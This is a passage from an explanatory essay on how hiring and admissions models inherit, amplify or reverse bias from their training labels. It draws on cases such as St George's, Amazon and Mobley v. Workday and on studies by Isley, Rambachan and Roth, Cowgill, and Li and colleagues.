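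The gap also depends on the number of places. With 400 places, the firm would take all 250 qualified men and 150 of the qualified women. With 500, it would take every qualified applicant, and the difference in scores would have no effect. The gap is therefore widest when there are few places for the number of qualified applicants, which is also when firms have the most reason to use a ranking.

The example is extreme because it assumes that qualified applicants of the same sex all get the same score. In real data, other features also explain part of why a panel prefers one qualified person to another, so scores vary within each sex. Suppose the scores of qualified men and women follow bell curves centred on 0.60 and 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top 250 would contain about 210 men and 40 women. With a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be about 173 men and 77 women.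 If the features predicted every decision perfectly, the model would select the same 150 men and 100 women as the panel. So the ranking enlarges the gap most when features other than sex explain little of the panel's choice between qualified people.

The example also assumes that the model can infer everyone's sex, that the panel recognised all the qualified applicants, and that the firm has enough data to estimate both rates well. Under other assumptions, a model can choose better than the people whose decisions it learned from.

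The callback data from Boston and Chicago allow a rough check on how the cut-off works with real employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan fitted a small statistical model to the callbacks for a third of their résumés and used it to sort the rest into a stronger and a weaker half. These are the callback rates:

| | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| African-American names | 8.6% | 5.4% |

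The four groups are almost equal in size, and applicants with White names received about 60% of the callbacks. Suppose a model learned only these four rates. Its scores could widen the employers' gap or remove it, depending on the cut-off. An employer who called the top quarter of applicants would reach only people with White names. Calling the top half would reach equal numbers of both, because the stronger résumés with African-American names rank above the weaker ones with White names.

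### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began using a computer program to assess applicants. The task resembled hiring. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the school's assessors, wanted to save time and make the assessments more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote the program to imitate them.

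*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the school modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

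Some staff noticed these rules in an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister told the House of Commons that the school had accepted the findings (UK Parliament, *St. George's medical school*). The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

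Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as the program's training data. In the older accounts, a person appears to have done the fitting by analysing the selectors' choices and adjusting the rules until the scores matched those choices. Gradient descent automates this kind of adjustment, and in both cases success means agreeing with the earlier decisions.

Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They are probably right about where the bias came from, but the correlation can't show that the amount of bias stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum describes the correlation as agreement with the panel in 90–95% of cases. If so, the program and the panel would have disagreed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. Even with that much agreement, the program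 could have been noticeably harsher or milder than the panel towards women and minorities.

The school didn't look unusually biased from the outside. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little unless you know how many people from each group applied, and the application form didn't collect that information. The program was easier to investigate than the panel, because investigators could read its rules and find the points it deducted but could not have inspected a selector's private preferences.

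### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most famous case of a biased hiring model is much less well documented. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the main account, is a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built software to search for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

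By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for software development and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing common programming languages. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but they could still discriminate in other ways.

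Dastin doesn't say what the labels were, though people often cite the case as proof that a model learned from biased hiring decisions. The models may have learned from records of whom Amazon hired, or looked for people who resembled past applicants. Goodman, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that looking for résumés like those in the training data virtually guarantees the same demographics as the existing workforce. That could happen even if every past hiring decision had been fair.

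It is also unclear how much the tool affected anyone's chances. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. By then the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random. The sources traced these problems to the data too. Amazon might well have abandoned the tool even if it had treated men and women alike.

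## Is it enough to delete gender and race from the records?

Amazon's edits to its recruiting models dealt only with the gendered terms it had found. An employer could go further and delete the gender column, the names and every other direct mention of gender before training. Whether this works depends on how much the remaining features reveal about gender and on whether the labels are biased.

### How other features reveal a deleted trait

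A single hint of gender is usually weak, but many hints combined can be strong. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men mention a certain hobby on their résumés. Given the résumés of one random woman and one random man, someone who guessed which was which from the hobby alone, tossing a coin when both or neither mentioned it, would be right 60% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.60. Counting up ten independent hints of the same strength gives an AUC of 0.81, and counting up fifty gives 0.98. Someone deleting gender from the records would probably leave all fifty in place, since none of them looks like information about gender.

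Deleting the gender column doesn't change the scores the model is trained to predict. If managers gave women lower scores than equally good men, any combination of the remaining features that separates women from men helps to predict those scores. Gradient descent increases the weights on that combination without anyone instructing the model to look for gender.

Suppose each man's label is his true score plus b points, and each woman's is her true score minus b points. Write π(x) for the probability that an applicant with features x is a man. The average label for those features, which the model approximates, is then

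f(x) = E[true score | x] + b × π(x) − b × (1 − π(x)) = E[true score | x] + b × (2π(x) − 1)

If half the applicants are men and the features don't help predict gender, π is 0.5 for everyone and the last term is zero. If the features predict gender perfectly, the model adds b for every man and subtracts b for every woman, as if the gender column were still there. If they predict it only weakly, part of the bias remains.

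The same reasoning applies to race, which the program at St George's inferred from surname and place of birth.

### An experiment with a known bias

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured this effect on 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most applicants got between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the applicants' true quality and then added an artificial bias against women. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1, and added it to a man's score or subtracted it from a woman's, so on average a man ended up 2b points ahead of an equally good woman. They repeated the experiment with values of b from 0 to 2.5.

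The researchers in this experiment could measure exactly how much of the model's gender gap was undeserved because they had added the bias themselves. An exact measurement isn't possible with real hiring records, because nobody knows the true scores.

They converted the résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters into embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. With some structured data added, each application became about 1,000 numbers. The researchers left out gender and other explicit demographic features, because an admissions model in real use probably couldn't legally include them. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to the biased scores and used it to score applications held out from training.

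They measured the fitted model's bias with an automated correspondence test. Language models wrote a male and a female version of each application by changing pronouns, titles, words such as "son" or "waitress", and fraternity or sorority memberships. Each version also received the name of a past applicant of that gender from the same country. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

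Isley and colleagues prove that this bias has two parts:

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + 2b × E[π(male version) − π(female version)]

Here ν is the model trained on the biased scores, and μ is the model trained on the true ones. The expression in brackets is how much the estimated probability of being a man changes when only the gender cues change. So the trained model's bias equals the bias it would have had with true labels, plus the gap in the labels multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal gender. This follows from the formula for f(x) above, by subtracting the prediction for the female version from the prediction for the male one.

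In the admissions data, changing the cues moved the probability by 91.2 percentage points. A separate model could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. The bias of the model trained on true scores was −0.67, meaning that it gave the male version of an application 0.67 points less than the female version. With these two estimates, the formula gives:

| Advantage b | Bias with true labels | 2b × 0.912 | Bias of the trained model |
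|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.67 | +1.82 | +1.15 |
| 2.5 | −0.67 | +4.56 | +3.89 |

At b = 1, the same application scores 1.15 points higher with a man's name and pronouns. The gaps the researchers measured directly were almost identical to the formula's predictions. Correspondence tests alone can miss bias in the labels, as the row for 0.37 shows. At that value, the labels favour men by about three-quarters of a point, but the test would show no gap because two errors happen to cancel out.

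The researchers also simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b rose, the share of women admitted fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 almost none were admitted. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. A b of 2.5 is very large, since it puts men five points ahead on a scale where most applicants are within seven points of one another.

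The formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender. Real assessors might be harsher on mothers than on other women, or biased only when two candidates are closely matched. Isley and colleagues expect the general lesson to hold in such cases, although the exact arithmetic would change.

### A penalty without biased labels

The −0.67 needs explaining, because that model learned from the unaltered scores. The researchers consider it unlikely that the admissions officers preferred women, because models with a richer set of features, including details of past grades that the embeddings captured poorly, showed almost no bias on the same scores.

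They suggest instead that the embeddings missed something that was relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so the model used gender cues as a substitute for it. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

A model can learn to score women lower even when the decisions it is trained on are fair. Suppose a firm hires exactly those applicants who pass a programming test, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women pass. If the test results aren't among the features and the résumés say nothing else about programming skill, a model trained on the firm's decisions will learn to predict 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, and a word such as "women's" will lower the score. Every label is correct, but the model underrates each woman who passed the test and overrates each man who failed it.

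Isley and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation of the Amazon result, which people usually attribute to biased hiring decisions. The published facts about Amazon fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. How to repair such a model depends on the cause, because adding test results would help the imaginary firm, whereas a firm with prejudiced managers would need different labels or a different choice of features. One way to find the cause is to add the job-relevant features that seem to be missing and see whether the gap closes, as it did for the unaltered admissions scores. If a gap remains, it could still be due to another feature that nobody thought of.

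### Redaction, independence and averaging

The obvious remedy is to redact gender cues from the text before giving it to the model. Isley and colleagues had language models replace "he" and "she" with "they" and swap names for a placeholder. They also redacted titles, family roles, women's sports teams, sororities and single-sex schools, so the method would have caught the "women's chess club captain" of the Amazon story. It left in references to other people's gender, as well as professions and interests that merely correlate with gender, such as nursing, engineering or ballet.

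A model could still predict the applicants' gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 0.81. That is much lower than 0.996, but enough for a model to pass on part of the bias in the labels.

A model that scores redacted applications nevertheless passes the correspondence test, because the male and female versions of an application become the same text after redaction and so get the same score. Passing shows only that the model does not use the cues the researchers swapped. The model can still give lower scores to people whose careers and hobbies resemble those of past female applicants.

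A stricter method transforms the features until they are statistically independent of gender, so that no model could predict gender from them. The researchers analysed this method mathematically but didn't include it in their tests. Any decision based on such features is also independent of gender, so women must make up the same proportion of those admitted as of the applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 200 places, and 120 of the 200 best applicants are women. The method would admit about 100 women, so at least 20 of those 120 women would lose their places. In the United States, the method might also count as illegal gender balancing.

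A third approach is to score both the male and the female version of every application and take the average. This also passes the correspondence test, because the score is the same whichever version the applicant sent in. But averaging removes the whole gap between the versions, including the −0.67 that served as a proxy for missing information. Women lose points they had been getting indirectly for strengths the embeddings missed. In the tests, averaging generally did better than redaction, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the approach the researchers propose.

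### Scoring on criteria that experts name

Isley and colleagues propose giving the model only what admissions staff consider relevant, instead of giving it everything and trying to remove gender. Together with the staff, they drew up 396 criteria, of which 335 concern academic performance, such as grades in microeconomics or the applicant's main subject. Another 39 cover the recommendation letters, 14 the quality of the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. Language models scored every application on each criterion, and an ordinary regression then learned how much weight to give each one.

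Although the model still learned from the biased scores, it gave the male and female versions of an application virtually the same score at every value of b. Its top 20% also had the most even balance of men and women and the highest average true score of all the methods tested.

A model can sometimes choose better people with less information. The hiring panel from the last section hired 60% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. If the two groups are equal in size and equally likely to do the job well, a model without any hint of gender predicts 0.5 for every qualified applicant, while a model with gender predicts 0.6 for the men and 0.4 for the women. Adding gender lowers the average squared error by 0.01 when measured against the panel's decisions, but raises it by the same amount when measured against how people would do in the job.

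The general rule takes one line. Among people who are alike in all other features, let V be the variance that an extra feature adds to the predictions, and let C be the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. With enough data, adding the feature changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

V − 2C

averaged over all such groups of people. If the labels are correct, C equals V, the change is −V, and an extra feature can't hurt. If the labels are biased, C may be much smaller than V or even negative. In the example, V is 0.01 and C is zero.

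In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that the model without the extra feature is at least as good whenever C is zero or negative. For a simple linear relationship, this means leaving out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. When the only errors in the labels are independent random noise, the usual advice to include every feature still holds.

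The paper's main example is predicting crime from arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. Yet the police are also more likely to arrest that person again. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better, but may predict crime worse.

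Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also returned to the health-cost case, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that the original researchers had released. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, whatever the number of places in the care programme. It also selected more Black patients.

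It is hard to know which features to drop, because the rule depends on the true outcome and developers rarely have it. For 25,918 felony cases from one American county, the researchers had real records of later arrests but had to simulate the actual offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some of their assumptions and hurt under others. Developers can choose features without the true outcome by using a list of criteria from experts, which keeps the features the experts would use to judge that outcome.

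In the admissions data, a larger model that combined the embeddings with the 396 criteria predicted the biased scores better than the criteria alone, but predicted the true scores worse. A developer with only the biased scores to test on would have wrongly picked the larger model.

### How far the result reaches

The bias in this experiment followed a simple rule that the researchers added, and did not reflect any admissions officer's prejudice. The study also covers only gender, at one programme in one year.

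The test also favoured the criteria because the "true" scores came from admissions officers, and the researchers had built the criteria by reading the officers' guidelines, watching them work and joining their discussions. It is not surprising that a model restricted to what the officers look for agrees well with their scores. If the officers misjudge what makes a good student, the criteria will probably repeat their mistake. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the original scores may contain noise or bias.

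The criteria also took a lot of time and expertise to draw up, and biased labels can still distort the weights. If women do more public service and assessors mark women down, a model may learn to give public service too little weight, even though it is a legitimate criterion and the model is not given anyone's gender. This effect seems to have been small in the admissions data, since the share of women stayed stable as b increased. It might be larger at a firm with vaguer criteria, such as "confidence" or "cultural fit".

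Deleting a trait is sometimes a mistake. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) distinguishes errors in labels from errors in features, and points out that knowing a person's group can correct errors in features. Suppose that 40% of the men with a career gap do a job well but 70% of the women do, perhaps because more of the women had stopped work to look after children. If half of the applicants with a gap are women and the model can't tell who they are, it gives everyone with a gap a 55% chance of doing the job well, which underrates the women. If the labels are accurate, the developers could fix this by adding gender to the features or fitting a separate model for each group. If the labels are biased, either change would let the model copy the bias in full. In medicine, too, group membership can help predict a patient's risk, so excluding it can discard useful information.

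### Mobley v. Workday

A pending American lawsuit raises the question of proxies in real hiring software. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and some use its tools to compare applicants with job advertisements. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the company in 2023. He says employers using these tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Other applicants have joined him, and together they allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

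One of them, Jill Hughes, claims that hiring algorithms can pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* mentions employment gaps as another such sign. Deleting every reference to illness from a résumé would still leave the job dates, which reveal any gaps. If past managers turned down people with gaps, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, whether the gap was for cancer treatment or a year of travel.

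On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed Hughes's claim to go ahead. Her decision concerned procedure, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris. Workday had argued that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, and the judge disagreed. Workday didn't dispute at that stage that the allegations were sufficient, according to the firm. The ruling therefore provides no evidence that Workday's tools use such signs.

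Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro that its tools judge applicants by their qualifications and ignore traits such as race and age, that it tests its products rigorously, and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Even if the tools do ignore those traits, they could still put some groups at an unfair disadvantage. In the admissions experiment, neither the embeddings model nor the criteria model had a gender column, but the embeddings model favoured men and the criteria model did not. To judge Workday's tools, one would need to know which features they use, what their labels recorded, and how applicants from different groups fared.

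The two sides disagree about this too. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a Duane Morris podcast, the plaintiffs say that the tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same logic for many employers. They also say that the gap in rejections between Black applicants and others is more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce. That figure measures how hard it is to explain the gap by chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 90.0% and 90.8% would produce a figure above 18.

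Since June the parties have mostly fought over whether applicants can sue as a group. The judge refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims; Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the ruling under 6 July. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action, which could cover millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim.

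Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on the two filings, sets out the company's arguments. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the gaps, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed tool as from nearly 500 that hadn't. By mid-November 2026 the court had not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Judge Lin had set a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

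## Can a model do better than the biased decisions it was trained on?

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions inherits the bias for some labels but not for others. Critics of hiring software often argue that such a model must be biased, which the paper calls folk wisdom. In its main case, the more biased the managers are against a group, the more a model trained on their records favours that group.

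The difference comes from two labels that people often confuse. Every applicant has a value for "was hired", but only the people hired have one for "performed well", which makes it a selective label. Banks have the same problem, since they never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. Rambachan and Roth take the idea of selective labels from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018).

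### Why the missing labels are hard to replace

Pollsters who reach too few young people can give each young respondent more weight. A firm could try something similar when it trains a model to predict performance. If it hired one in ten of the applicants with a career gap, the developers could count each of those hires ten times.

This works only if the people hired resemble the people rejected. If the people hired are the few who did well at interview, as in the earlier example, the weights just count each member of an unusual group ten times. Statisticians call the interview impression an unobservable, because the manager knew it but the data don't contain it.

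De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when no relevant factors are missing from the data. This can happen when decisions are consistent. If managers reject everyone with a career gap, the records contain no hired people with gaps to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to add to the training data. That seems reasonable where experts agree because they are right, but hiring managers may agree because they share a prejudice, and then the added data would put the prejudice back.

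### When a model reverses the bias

Suppose applicants' performance, if hired, would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 for both men and women, and managers can judge it perfectly. They hire every man above 50 but only women above 70. The men they hire average 75 and the women 85. If a model is given only an applicant's sex and is trained on the performance of those hired, it predicts 75 for every man and 85 for every woman. A firm that ranked applicants by these predictions would put all the women first.

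Every label here is correct. The managers' bias affects only who gets into the data. Because they demanded more of women than of men, only very good female candidates got in.

With "hired" as the label, the same records give the opposite result, and the model predicts 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. A third option is to keep all the applicants and enter a performance of 0 for those rejected, which Rambachan and Roth say is common in certain medical applications. Men then average 37.5 and women 25.5. The table shows what each model predicts for women as the managers' cut-off for them changes while the men's stays at 50.

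| Women's cut-off | Performance, hired women only | Hired or not | Performance, with 0 for those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 50 (same as men) | 75 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 85 | 0.30 | 25.5 |
| 90 | 95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

As the managers get harsher, the predictions in the first column rise and those in the other two fall. Rambachan and Roth call the rise "bias reversal" and the fall "bias inheritance". Reversal can also hurt a group that past managers favoured. For example, with a cut-off of 30 for women, the model trained on performance predicts 65 for women and 75 for men.

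The model in this example knows only the applicant's sex, but the argument is more general. Let x be the performance that the recorded features suggest, and let u be the correction that the manager makes after seeing things the data leave out. Managers hire a man if x + u is at least c, and a woman if it is at least c + τ, where τ measures the bias. Among the women they hire with features x, average performance is

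x + E[u | u ≥ c + τ − x]

Raising τ removes the lowest values of u from the average, so the prediction rises or stays the same. If a résumé suggests a performance of 60 and corrections are spread evenly between −20 and +20, the men hired with that résumé under a cut-off of 50 average 65, and the women hired under a cut-off of 70 average 75. For a résumé that suggests 80, the men average 80 and the women 85.

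Reversal fails if the features contain everything the managers knew, because u in the formula would then always be zero and the model would predict 80 for both the man and the woman with the second résumé. Reversal also requires an unbiased measure of performance. In the first example, if supervisors rated every woman 10 points too low, the model would predict 75 for both sexes, and with a larger penalty it would predict higher scores for men.

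Rambachan and Roth assume that managers hold one group to a higher standard, which economists call taste-based discrimination. They warn that the result may differ if managers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another. The result still holds when managers make random errors in judgment, provided that the errors are independent of performance and have a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve.

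Removing the applicant's sex from the data has a less predictable effect. In the first example, the model would predict 78.75 for everyone. If other features reveal sex almost perfectly, the model favours women as before, so the kind of proxy that hurt women in the admissions experiment would help them here. If the features reveal sex only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

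Rambachan and Roth checked their theory on records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which officers had searched someone and simulated biased policing by treating some of the searches as if they had never happened. They also hid the officers' stated reasons from the models, so that the simulated officers knew something the models didn't. As the bias against African Americans grew, a model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. The simulation used records of real stops, but the researchers built in the conditions that the theory requires.

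A reversed bias is still an error. The average applicant in the first example would score 50, so the model overrates men by 25 points and women by 35. It ranks women first although the two groups are equally good. The theorem also shows only that more bias against a group raises the model's predictions for that group, which may not be enough to put it ahead.

Performance records can still expose the managers' bias. *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019) describes a test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, that compares the people in each group who were barely good enough to be hired. In the example, the weakest man hired performs at 50 and the weakest woman at 70, so the managers must have held women to a higher standard. Comparing averages can mislead, because if men's performance ranged only from 0 to 80 and managers hired everyone above 50, the men hired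 would average 65 and the women 75 even though the decisions were unbiased.

### How inconsistent decisions can help

Managers are also inconsistent, and this can help a model trained on their decisions. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that erratic choices work like accidental experiments. A recruiter who normally passes over graduates of unknown colleges may interview one on a good day, and the records then include the result. This inconsistency affects who gets a chance, unlike random label errors, which make the recorded answers wrong.

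In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One is more likely to pass the interview, but the recruiter prefers the other. Weather, mood or a sports result sometimes changes the decision, so the recruiter picks the better candidate a fraction q of the time, where q is at most one half. The label is 1 for a candidate who gets an offer and 0 for everyone else, including those the recruiter never interviewed. If the better candidate passes with probability p₁ and the preferred one with probability p₀, their average labels are q × p₁ and (1 − q) × p₀. The trained model always picks the candidate with the higher average label.

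Suppose the better candidate passes 60% of interviews and the preferred one 20%.

| How often the recruiter picks the better candidate | Average label, better candidate | Average label, preferred candidate | Recruiter's success rate | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 28% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 32% | 60% |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the model copies the recruiter exactly. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it drops the exceptions in which the recruiter happened to pick the better candidate. Once q exceeds p₀ / (p₀ + p₁), which is 25% here, the model switches to picking the better candidate every time.

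The threshold is lower when the bias hides a large difference in quality. If the pass rates were 60% and 50%, the recruiter would have to pick the better candidate more than 45% of the time. If the two candidates were equally good, the threshold would be 50%, which is why the model in the 1,000-applicant example turned a 60–40 split into a list of men.

This label, which gives a zero to everyone rejected, is the one in the last column of the earlier table. Rambachan and Roth show that it inherits bias. The two results are compatible. More bias still lowers the model's estimate of the disfavoured candidate, as their theorem says. In the bottom row, the average labels make the better candidate look only 1.3 times as good as the other, when the true ratio is 3. But the better candidate still ranks first, so the model picks them every time. A model can therefore inherit part of a recruiter's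 bias and still choose better than the recruiter.

The argument depends on what tips the recruiter's decision. Cowgill assumes that the deciding factor is unrelated to the candidate's quality, whereas Rambachan and Roth's reversal requires managers to know something useful that isn't in the data. Cowgill also shows that if interviewers mark down the disfavoured group harshly enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing interviewees will remove the bias. The consistency that makes experts valuable may also make them poor labellers, because they seldom try anything they consider unpromising.

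Developers could miss the best opportunities to use a model if they look only at how well it fits past decisions. A model will fit erratic decisions poorly because they are hard to predict, but it could improve most on the recruiters who make them.

### A field experiment with software engineers

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested these ideas at a large company hiring software engineers at one location. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications, several hundred thousand in all. The features came from the résumés and included education, previous employers, listed skills, and how often each word appeared. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer. The developers ignored that applicants had to pass a human screener before they could receive an offer, so the data had the flaw that Cowgill's theory describes.

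In the experiment, the algorithm overrode the human screeners' choices of whom to interview in randomly selected cases. Neither the candidates nor the screeners knew about the experiment. The employees who interviewed the candidates face to face didn't know how each had been selected.

The algorithm picked some candidates whom the screeners would have rejected. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both would have picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. If productivity followed a bell curve, the typical such hire would be more productive than about 58–66% of the comparison group.

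The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges. As the theory predicts, the gains came mostly from candidates whom screeners had rarely chosen but judged inconsistently. Whether the algorithm favoured or penalised a feature was a poor guide to whether candidates with that feature benefited. An algorithm can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced candidates if the screeners penalised it more. The points that the St George's program deducted are similarly incomplete evidence, because nobody could tell how many the human panel would have deducted.

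The experiment covers one job at one company. The firm wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find, whereas in most hiring candidates compete for a fixed number of places. The interview result also partly measures agreement with the firm's preferences, because the algorithm was trained on offers made by employees of the same firm. The productivity result is less open to this objection, but it covers only people who passed the interviews and accepted offers. Cowgill lists the study among the working papers on his CV.

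### Interviewing people in order to learn

A firm that replaces its screeners with a consistent model loses the accidental experiments that their inconsistency created. If the model never selects graduates of a certain college, next year's data will contain no new evidence about them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied an algorithm that experiments deliberately, selecting some applicants because the firm knows too little about people like them. Computer scientists call this type of task a contextual bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing.

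The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of success:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a firm has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 12% of them, and has interviewed 25 theatre graduates and hired 8%. An ordinary model ranks the economists higher. But the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the economists and 5.4 for the theatre graduates. With a bonus of two standard errors, their scores are roughly 15% and 19%, so the exploring algorithm picks a theatre graduate. If the firm eventually interviews 400 theatre graduates and still hires only 8%, their score falls to about 11% and the economists rank first again.

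Li and colleagues had data on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from the application alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained an ordinary supervised model and an exploring one to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They used only applicants the firm had interviewed, because treating everyone else as a failure would confuse the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' quality.

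The researchers trained the first versions of both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose as many of the later applicants for interviews as the recruiters had. Both models kept learning from the results.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
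| Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models roughly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire, but they had opposite effects on racial diversity. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the later applicants. Their share was less than a third of that among the applicants the supervised model selected, and nearly twice that among those the exploring model selected. Under the exploring model, the Asian share of interviewees fell from 57% to 43%, while the White share hardly changed. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

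The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the missing results by giving more weight to similar applicants who were interviewed. This correction fails when recruiters have useful private information or never select a certain type of applicant. Neither problem seems serious here, because recruiters saw little beyond the standardised application data and every applicant the models chose had some estimated chance of an interview.

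The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could also test whether recruiters spotted talent that wasn't recorded in the data. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot such talent, the strict ones should have chosen better interviewees, but the applicants they chose were no more likely to be hired. This may also help explain why the supervised model didn't reverse any bias against Black and Hispanic applicants, since a model can do that only if managers select on information that isn't in the data.

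A simpler comparison, using only people who were interviewed, supports the same conclusion. The researchers built a model of the recruiters' preferences, then ranked the interviewees with both that model and the supervised model. The firm hired about 7% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiters' model's ranking, and 17% of those who were in the top half of only the supervised model's.

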